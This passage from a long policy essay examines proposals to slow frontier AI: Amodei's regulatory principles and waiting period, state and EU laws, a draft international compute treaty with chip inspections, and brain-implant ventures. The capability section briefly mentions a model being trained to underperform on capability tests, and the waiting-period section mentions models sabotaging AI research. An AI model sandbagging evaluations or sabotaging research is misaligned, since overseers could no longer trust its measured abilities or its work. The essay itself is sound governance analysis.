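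But companies would write these assessments themselves, and thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document.

The second principle, mandatory testing, would give officials evidence that didn't come from the company. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. They would also try to breach the security around the models' weights. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could, after a defined administrative process, block the model's release, internal use or further training.

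Amodei had asked for part of this before. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they ship.

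Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was narrower. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), it would allow a model to be blocked only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. These thresholds are reasonable for a disclosure law, but an agency would struggle to prove that a half-trained model threatens 50 people, so the rule would rarely stop a training run.

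The third principle would make embedded evaluators compulsory at every frontier company. They could be civil servants or come from licensed private organisations. Amodei's precedent is bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks all year. Such access helps only if someone acts on what the evaluators find. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, reviewers at the Federal Reserve found that the bank's supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough.

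Finding independent auditors is also difficult. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that the available auditors come from the same small movement as Anthropic and often depend on its circle for money. It offers more insinuation than proof, but the overlap is probably real because few people outside the AI companies and their critics have the necessary skills. Government evaluators would reduce the problem if the government could hire enough of them.

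### How much a waiting period slows

The fourth principle is the speed limit. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a long passage in which Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data, which they have done for years. At the other is full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. He proposes that, for its first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model be barred from helping to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

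If a generation of models takes *T* months to build, the law adds a wait of *w* months, and everyone stops work during the wait, progress falls from 1/*T* to 1/(*T* + *w*) generations a month, a proportional reduction of *w*/(*T* + *w*). The table gives the reduction for three waits, including the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted for itself.

| Time to build one generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
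|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 3 months | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 month | 32% | 67% | 75% |
| 1 week | 67% | 90% | 93% |

A three-month wait thus slows a six-month cycle by a third and a one-month cycle by three quarters. There can be only about four generations a year, however fast AI gets at building AI. The rule is attractive because it is only a small burden if recursive self-improvement turns out to be slow. AI Futures Project makes the same argument for a stricter version, in which only models that finished training at least nine months ago may do AI research. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to oppose such a rule, since they would expect it to matter rarely.

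Häggström, who thinks developers should stop, guesses that six more generations remain before humans lose control. He multiplies that by Anthropic's 14 days and gets 84 days. With the legal wait instead, the same calculation gives 12 to 18 months, within the range of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

But these figures are upper bounds, because work with older models continues during the wait. If the previous model does the same research at half the speed of the new one, it completes a month and a half of the work in a three-month wait. A six-month cycle then takes seven and a half months instead of nine, and progress falls by 20% instead of 33%. With a one-month cycle, the old model finishes all the work in two months, before the wait is over. Later generations would have to rely on still older models, which would bring the reduction back up. The wait works best when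 each model is a far better researcher than the last, which is also when the danger is greatest.

Companies could weaken the speed limit further. They could release a series of models, none "significantly" more capable than the one before, unless the agency compares each model with the last one that completed the waiting period. They could also describe capability research as safety research. Anthropic currently decides for itself which is which, as Tech Trenches complains. AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so that their competitors would also get any capability gains from it.

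A wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps develop the next one. Under the nine-month version, the public would normally get a model before AI researchers could use it, the reverse of current practice. The wait would also delay the point at which any model had both the ability and the opportunity to sabotage AI research.

### Compute or capability

Amodei's fifth principle is pacing by capability. A qualified agency would define capability levels and set safety and security requirements for each. It would block the training or use of any model that passed a level without meeting the requirements, and would not have to show that the model was about to cause harm. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for this role. He does not specify the levels. Diario TI reports that he prefers this design to a cap on computing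 power.

A compute threshold has a major legal advantage because a company can work out before training whether it will cross it. But thresholds go out of date as training runs grow. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York chose 10²⁶. Hot Air reproduces an unattributed claim that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷ and that Anthropic's draft bill still set the threshold at 10²⁵, a hundredth of that. If the claim is right, the bill would have covered many models well behind the frontier. That would matter much more if crossing the threshold triggered costly tests than if it only required filling in a form.

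Capability is closer to what people are worried about, but nobody can measure it until at least part of the model exists. A company could also train its model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by retraining the model on the tested tasks and checking the company's research for signs of it. The group suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index and keeping some of the tests private. Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A law can use compute or revenue to determine which companies it covers, and capability to determine what they must do.

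AI Futures Project would eventually have the law limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law would cap it, for example at 1% a month. If three companies were at that limit for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. AI Futures Project admits that this is enormous compared with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. It proposes the figure because its illustrative estimate for development at full speed is 75%. Unlike a wait or a compute limit, such a rule would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But it depends on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate well.

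### What existing laws can do

The EU has the strongest powers in force. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies with models above the compute threshold must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can therefore keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop a company in California from training the model or using it to build the next one. The Act slows development only as far as the company fears losing European customers.

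California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but they don't have to wait for a reply. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Large developers have annual revenue of at least $500 million, so each fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

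New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban, which was the only provision that could have blocked a release. Illinois's SB 315 is also similar but relies more on outside audits. An audit can embarrass a company into fixing a problem, which may delay a release, but neither state limits how fast companies can develop AI.

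The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a wider reach, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's terms. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

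### Congress at the end of 2026

Congress had several proposals to choose from but had apparently passed none by early December. The White House published a legislative framework in the spring. In April, the Colorado Politics opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026) urged Congress to build on the framework with stricter expectations for the most advanced models, and warned that the states would otherwise pass conflicting laws.

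The most developed proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June. It would place duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Lawyers at DLA Piper thought these duties drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would therefore probably have done more to extend disclosure requirements nationwide than to slow developers down.

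The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Trade unions and consumer groups attacked this part, and the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, refused to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Amodei also opposes broadly overriding state laws, but according to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI says that Anthropic's lobbyists aim for much lighter oversight than its essays suggest.

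A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently outlawing superintelligence with no conditions for lifting the ban. Amodei's plan is stricter than the disclosure laws but less strict than this bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, so he might not sign even a bill that passed both houses.

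Voters seem to want AI regulation more than their representatives do. In a survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That doesn't mean they want a 90-day wait, which few of them are likely to have heard of. Fist and Khan worry that after a disaster a frightened public will demand action and get a crude policy, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. They would rather have officials work out now which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level, so that a narrower rule is ready if needed.

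### The economic case for starting slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be disastrous. Society learns over time how likely a disaster is. The crucial assumption is that some of the harm is irreversible, because a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it. The best policy is then usually to adopt slowly at first and faster later, if no disaster happens in the meantime. This is an exception to economists' usual assumption that people should adopt a better technology as soon as it is profitable.

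An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Using AI in one sector earns 1 unit a month. There is a 10% chance that the technology has a hidden flaw. If it does, the flaw has a 5% chance of appearing in any given month, whether or not this sector uses AI. If the sector is using AI when the flaw appears, it suffers permanent damage of 1,000 units. The expected loss in the first month is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 units, more than the 1 unit earned, so the sector should wait. Each month in which no flaw appears makes it less likely that one exists. After nearly three years, the chance has fallen below 2% and the expected monthly loss is less than 1 unit, so the sector should start using AI.

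Now suppose that the sector could drop the technology and recover at a cost of 100. The expected loss in the first month is only 0.5, so the sector should start at once. If it could go back at no cost, it would have no reason to wait. So the argument for slowness depends on the harm being irreversible. People who expect to correct AI's mistakes as they appear can accept the model and still reject the speed limit.

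Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity. Using the technology this month adds only this month's output, but an irreversible disaster affects every later month too, and those months are worth more when growth is fast. In the model, companies adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for all sectors helps but generally isn't enough, because some sectors are more dangerous than others.

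Amodei's waiting period resembles a special rule for one dangerous sector, AI research. If a flawed model passes its flaws on to its successors, and they become too capable for anyone to correct, the harm would be almost impossible to reverse. Hospitals and factories could keep using the new model during the wait. Fist and Khan think limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move staff and computing power into bringing existing AI to other fields.

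The model's example assumes that the sector learns about the flaw without using the technology, which fits frontier AI badly. If people discover an AI system's dangers mostly by working with it, they learn little by waiting idly, and careful use on a small scale would be better. The 60 to 90 days are therefore worth much more with evaluators inside the company.

### Who checks the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

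An incompetent agency would sometimes approve a dangerous model. But companies can now release such a model without any approval, so the agency would make things worse only if companies became less careful once they had official approval. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every safety rule, and states could add stricter rules.

A malicious agency is more worrying, since it could hold back one company for political reasons and let its rival proceed. AI Futures Project concedes that its favourite design, the limit on risk, is especially open to this abuse because risk estimates are subjective. Fixed shares of computing power would affect every frontier company equally. A waiting period is also fairly hard to abuse, because it runs by the calendar and officials decide only how long it lasts and which models count as significantly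 more capable. Capability thresholds give officials more discretion. The risk of abuse is a good reason to start with a waiting period and to let courts review any order that blocks a particular model.

### Rules that outlast their methods

Rules can also lock in the methods of the companies that helped write them. If an agency requires the safeguards that today's leading companies use, a newcomer with a fundamentally safer design may have to add them anyway. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, proposes expiry dates and systematic data collection, so that legislators have to find out whether a rule worked before they renew it. He quotes Amodei's own warning that it is very easy "to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology advances quickly.

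The best protection is to regulate results, such as whether testers can steal the weights or get help with a biological weapon, and let the company choose the method. Even then, the tests will suit the kind of AI that exists when they are written. Expiry dates also help with this, though a deadlock in Congress could let the speed limit lapse just when AI is improving fastest.

### Rivals abroad

Hot Air's main objection is that the law would bind only American companies. Chinese labs released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. In September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a five-stage plan for AI that improves the methods it uses to build its successors. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering".

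How long the United States could slow down alone depends on its lead. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If a wait slows American progress by a third and China continues at the old American pace, the lead shrinks by a third of a month every month. A 6-month lead then lasts 18 months, and a 12-month lead lasts 36. If AI has shortened the cycle to a month and the wait slows progress by three quarters, the same leads last 8 and 16 months. The lead may already be smaller, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-6 Astra two months after Astra came out. But American companies also have better models that they haven't released.

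China's pace partly depends on America's, which these calculations leave out. AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and may steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Amodei would also block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres abroad. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially if China had to advance the frontier without anyone to follow.

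Together these replies justify a national speed limit for a year or two, but not for as long as solving alignment might take. AI Futures Project would set its risk limit at the level the United States could achieve alone, tighten it if China adopted similar rules, and loosen it if China sped up. The group would move to an international system as soon as possible.

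## An international agreement to halt or delay superintelligence

A national limit on the pace of AI development works only until rivals abroad catch up. An agreement that included China could last much longer, and campaigners and researchers have proposed several since 2025. The proposals differ on whether AI development should stop or only slow down, and on what has to happen before anyone builds superintelligence.

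### A sentence, a treaty and a scenario

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The one-sentence statement, quoted in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on building superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and stay in control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the supporters. The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

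This halt has no end date, and meeting both conditions would not automatically end it, because the wording only rules out lifting the ban before then. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. That is weak evidence of how much people would give up for a ban, since few would object to waiting until something is safe.

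The Statement also leaves open where developers should stop. If the law banned only superintelligence, a company could train larger and larger models until one turned out to be superintelligent, and by then the ban would be useless.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) avoids this problem by setting a far lower threshold. The report, written by members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow smaller runs without permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

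These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, which is more than the treaty would allow. If today's frontier models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit would be a thousandth of that. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a capability threshold, but they settle for a compute threshold and leave a wide margin.

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades. Before lifting it, governments might require a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single monitored project to build the next systems. Such agreement among experts looks distant. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

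The third proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the means as slower research, more transparency from AI labs, and a spread of power across more companies and countries.

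AI would keep improving in the meantime. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary by the podcast 80,000 Hours, describes a verified ban on runaway self-improvement. Even then, economic growth would be "roughly doubling every year", and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. It isn't clear whether the economy or its growth rate would double, but either would soon be unprecedented. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research, which doesn't fit these figures well. The plan is closer to pacing AI development, with superintelligence as the intended result.

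People disagree about how long a pause should last largely because they disagree about whether AI systems can do much of the alignment research. If AI systems can, ten extra years may be plenty. Scher and colleagues doubt that they can do it safely, because a system capable enough to solve alignment may already be dangerous if it is misaligned. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that could last much longer if necessary.

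### Caps with liability behind them

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes rules that one country could adopt alone and later extend by treaty. They would bar developers from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans, but let them keep improving tools that lack at least one of these properties. This limit is stricter than the Statement's because it also rules out AI that only equals people.

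Aguirre would first require companies to account for all the computation they use to train and run models. He would then set hard caps on the computation used for each, enforced partly through security features built into the chips. The draft treaty mainly restricts training, so a company could run as many copies of an old model as its monitored chips allowed. Aguirre's cap on running models would also limit how fast a finished system could work.

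Besides the caps, Aguirre proposes strict liability for the most dangerous systems, which means the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would be exempt. This would give companies a reason to choose safer designs without officials having to specify them.

Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected liability is only $10 billion. If it expects to earn $50 billion from the system, it will go ahead. Insurance doesn't solve this, because no insurer has $100 trillion either. Preventing catastrophe therefore depends mostly on Aguirre's caps, while liability deals with smaller harms.

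### How to count chips

Enforcing any cap requires finding the computers, which is feasible because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips and very few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few plants could record new chips as they leave the production line and track them through packaging and sale to a data centre.

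Countries would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are standard Nvidia chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. Countries would update it every 90 days, move registered clusters into declared facilities, and give two weeks' notice before transferring any AI chips.

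Other governments would check the register against satellite images, electricity use, sales records and whistleblower tips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

### What an inspector can see

Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. They can measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the machines. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one (inference). A data centre with slow cables could therefore still serve its customers, but large-scale training there would be impractical.

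The operator would also declare its workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. For training runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would examine the code and data on site, without taking copies away, and check that the developer used only approved methods. If they couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Scher and colleagues use as a precedent, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. A seal on a container of uranium shows that nobody has opened it. Chips are harder to monitor because they can switch from permitted to forbidden work in seconds. Chips that resist tampering and report their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues think that good versions are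 probably two to five years away, so the first inspectors would need continuous physical access.

### What can be hidden

Small clusters are the obvious gap in the draft treaty. At the chip speed it assumes, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in 12 days but would need 32 years for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. A secret project of this size could therefore break the treaty easily and still be far from the frontier, if algorithms did not improve.

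Forbidden training can also look like permitted use. In reinforcement learning, much of the time goes to generating the model's attempts, which is inference, and only the rest to learning from them. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so slow cables are probably a weaker safeguard than they were when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft.

The count would not include chips from an undeclared factory. Such a factory would most likely be in China, because it has a growing chip industry of its own. Algorithms are even harder to track, since a new training method can fit into a short file. The treaty would restrict research on such methods and rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes enforcement conceivable, though unpleasant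 for those people.

### How a fixed cap erodes

If better algorithms make training *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a training run at a fixed compute cap can achieve what would take *g*ᵗ times as much compute today. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, which gives 3⁵ = 243 after five years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

The factor of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor between 5.3 and 1.8. In January 2025, Amodei guessed about 4. These figures predate AI systems that do a large share of AI research. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, each year would bring two years' gains, and the factor would rise from 3 to 9.

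A ban on algorithmic research would slow progress by lowering the exponent. If it halved the exponent, the yearly factor would fall from 3 to the square root of 3, about 1.73. The table compares these cases, and its last column gives the time until a training run at the treaty's limit could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP today.

| Case | Yearly factor | Value of the cap after 5 years | Time to match 10²⁷ |
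|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the range | 1.8 | about 20 times | 12 years |
| Figure in the draft treaty | 3 | 243 times | 6 years |
| Fast end of the range | 5.3 | about 4,100 times | 4 years |
| AI doubles the pace | 9 | about 59,000 times | 3 years |
| Ban prevents half of the progress | 1.73 | about 16 times | 13 years |
| Ban prevents nine tenths | 1.12 | 1.7 times | 63 years |

A halt of several decades therefore cannot work without an effective ban on research. Inspections would become less effective as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 each year, the hidden cluster that would need 32 years to match today's frontier run could do so in 48 days after five years of progress. Averages may also understate the problem, because single inventions can bring sudden gains. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the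 design behind modern language models, with a 7.2-fold gain in efficiency.

Governments could instead lower the cap by a factor of 3 every year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the draft's current threshold for monitoring. The largest cluster allowed without registration would shrink from 16 H100s to a fifteenth of one H100, which has less computing power than a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor home computers and doubt that they could.

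It is also unclear whether a research ban can still work as intended. The proposal was to halt research before AI could automate much of it, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic's ratings of Claude suggest that this automation is already under way. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to restrict some uses of models that companies already have, and no one can control the copies of models that have been openly released.

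### If China or another country cheats

Governments face the same temptation as the companies in the race game, and inspections and sanctions are supposed to penalize those that give in to it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. A pause that bound only those two countries might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

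Smaller countries are easier to restrain. They need chips, and the treaty would let only its members buy chips or the machines that make them. Members could keep running AI services on monitored chips, so most countries would gain more by joining than by staying out. The United States and China are harder to restrain because each could build frontier AI largely with its own resources.

The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Four failures in half a century are tolerable for nuclear weapons, but if proponents of a superintelligence treaty are right about the danger, even one failure to prevent superintelligence would be too many.

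A country could also withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below current levels. Japan renounced that treaty in 1934 and built the ships it wanted. A country that expelled the inspectors and had 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. According to Scher and colleagues, destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would lengthen this to a decade or more, but their proposal keeps the chips because people would lose too many useful services without them.

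The draft's voting rules are another weakness. At first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which approves surprise inspections and acts by consensus. This seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the caps at once in an emergency, but after 30 days either country could veto the change. Since the caps need regular tightening if algorithms improve, either government could make them less effective over time by refusing to tighten them, without breaking any rule. As a practical safeguard, each country's own intelligence services would keep watching the other.

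### When the halt ends

If a cap limits training while factories keep producing chips, the capacity for a huge training run builds up. Suppose that over five years the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, growing to 32 times its original size, and algorithms become 243 times more efficient. If the cap were then lifted, developers could immediately do training worth 32 × 243, or nearly 7,800 times, what they could do at the start. Progress that the halt had delayed for five years might arrive within months. Some critics of pauses therefore think a halt could be more dangerous than steady development, which gives people time to adapt to each generation of models.

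The draft lets the Executive Council limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. AI chips last only a few years, so the stock soon stops growing if production stays constant. If the research ban also prevented 90% of algorithmic progress, the combined jump from chips and algorithms after five years would be less than twofold.

Governments could also lift the cap gradually. If they tripled it every year and tested the new models each time, the cap would take just over six years to rise from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This works only if the treaty is still in force when they start. If it collapses because each side suspects the other of cheating, both have a strong incentive to use all their chips immediately. This problem should be smaller under Plan A, because AI would keep improving under supervision, so a collapse would lead to a smaller jump in capabilities.

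### The power of the enforcers

An international agreement can't work unless someone holds a great deal of power. Under the draft treaty, two governments could decide who trains AI, which research is legal and who may buy chips. The treaty also allows for remote switches that would let the Executive Council disable chips whose use it can't verify. Either government could abuse its powers at home, for example by questioning scientists it dislikes under the pretext of enforcing the research ban.

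Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply to people who expect such a system soon, but it is much less persuasive to those who think superintelligence is decades away, because the surveillance would begin immediately.

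Requiring both governments to agree makes it difficult for either to turn the system against the rest of the world, but it also makes deadlock likely. Giving more countries a vote would spread the power but slow decisions. Europe, India and Japan are unlikely to accept rules from a council where they have no seat, although the draft allows the council to expand.

Enforcement could also start a war. Under the draft, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could go further to disrupt a project that continued anyway. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without facing nuclear retaliation, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States would risk such retaliation, so the threat of force is not very credible against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

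### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before the September 2026 summit, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments' statements match almost word for word, except that the Chinese text has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI". The agreement provides for the two countries to exchange views on risks and benefits, but does not limit what either may build.

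Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, each government would need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up.

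Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set slightly wider aims, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Xi had called on both countries to ensure AI "remains under human control".

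On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start. The announcement was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China win. But he still wanted to win, and said at the press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins." VOA reports that he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

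Scher and colleagues would also start with confidence-building and transparency, so the incident channel and shared testing methods could be first steps towards a treaty like theirs. By early December, neither government had announced any move to count chips or cap training.

American chip policy may make it harder to count chips later. Trump wants to sell China only older chips, and he acknowledged that China will make its own if it can't buy them. The limit on sales may slow Chinese developers for now. But American officials can trace a chip that Nvidia sells to a Chinese data centre far more easily than one made in a Chinese factory, and inspectors under a treaty would need access to every such factory.

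## Brain implants as a way to keep up with AI

Brain implants are meant to improve people's abilities, which treaties and limits on the pace of AI development don't do. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both supported slowing AI, but each has also co-founded a company that builds brain-computer interfaces, in the hope that people can merge with AI instead of falling behind it.

### The merger argument

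Musk argued in a 2017 speech in Dubai that AI will outperform people, who may then have nothing useful left to do. Kommersant's *Киборги уже существуют*, a collection of his statements, includes part of the speech. He said people could share in AI's abilities, but the link between brain and computer is too slow, especially for output, which has to pass through fingers or a voice. He thought a much faster link would let human and machine intelligence merge, and that this might both keep people useful and solve the problem of controlling AI.

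The argument for brain implants depends heavily on the claim that the slow link between brain and computer limits what people can do with computers. If people think more slowly than they can type or speak, a faster link won't help them much.

Altman reached a similar conclusion in the same year. According to Inc. Russia, he wrote on his blog that the merger might happen between 2025 and 2075, and he considered it the best case for humanity in an age of superintelligent AI. He was less concerned with bandwidth than with conflict, arguing that two species that both want to be dominant will fight unless they merge.

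Altman's company, Merge Labs, raised $252 million in its first funding round, with OpenAI among the investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. The company wants to replace electrodes with ultrasound, which could reach more neurons with less surgery. It has much less to show so far than Neuralink, which Musk co-founded in 2016.

Both men therefore sell AI and a product meant to help people keep up with it. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, which its chief executive co-founded, and will supply it with AI models. Inc. Russia points out that a successful Merge Labs could bring OpenAI more users. Neuralink has connected its implant to Grok, the AI model made by another of Musk's companies.

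These interests are a reason to be careful with the timetables, though they don't make the argument wrong. In 2019 Musk hoped that Neuralink would put an implant in a person by the end of 2020, but it didn't do so until January 2024. On 31 December 2025 he promised large-scale production and almost fully automated surgery during 2026. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and a little over 30 in late November.

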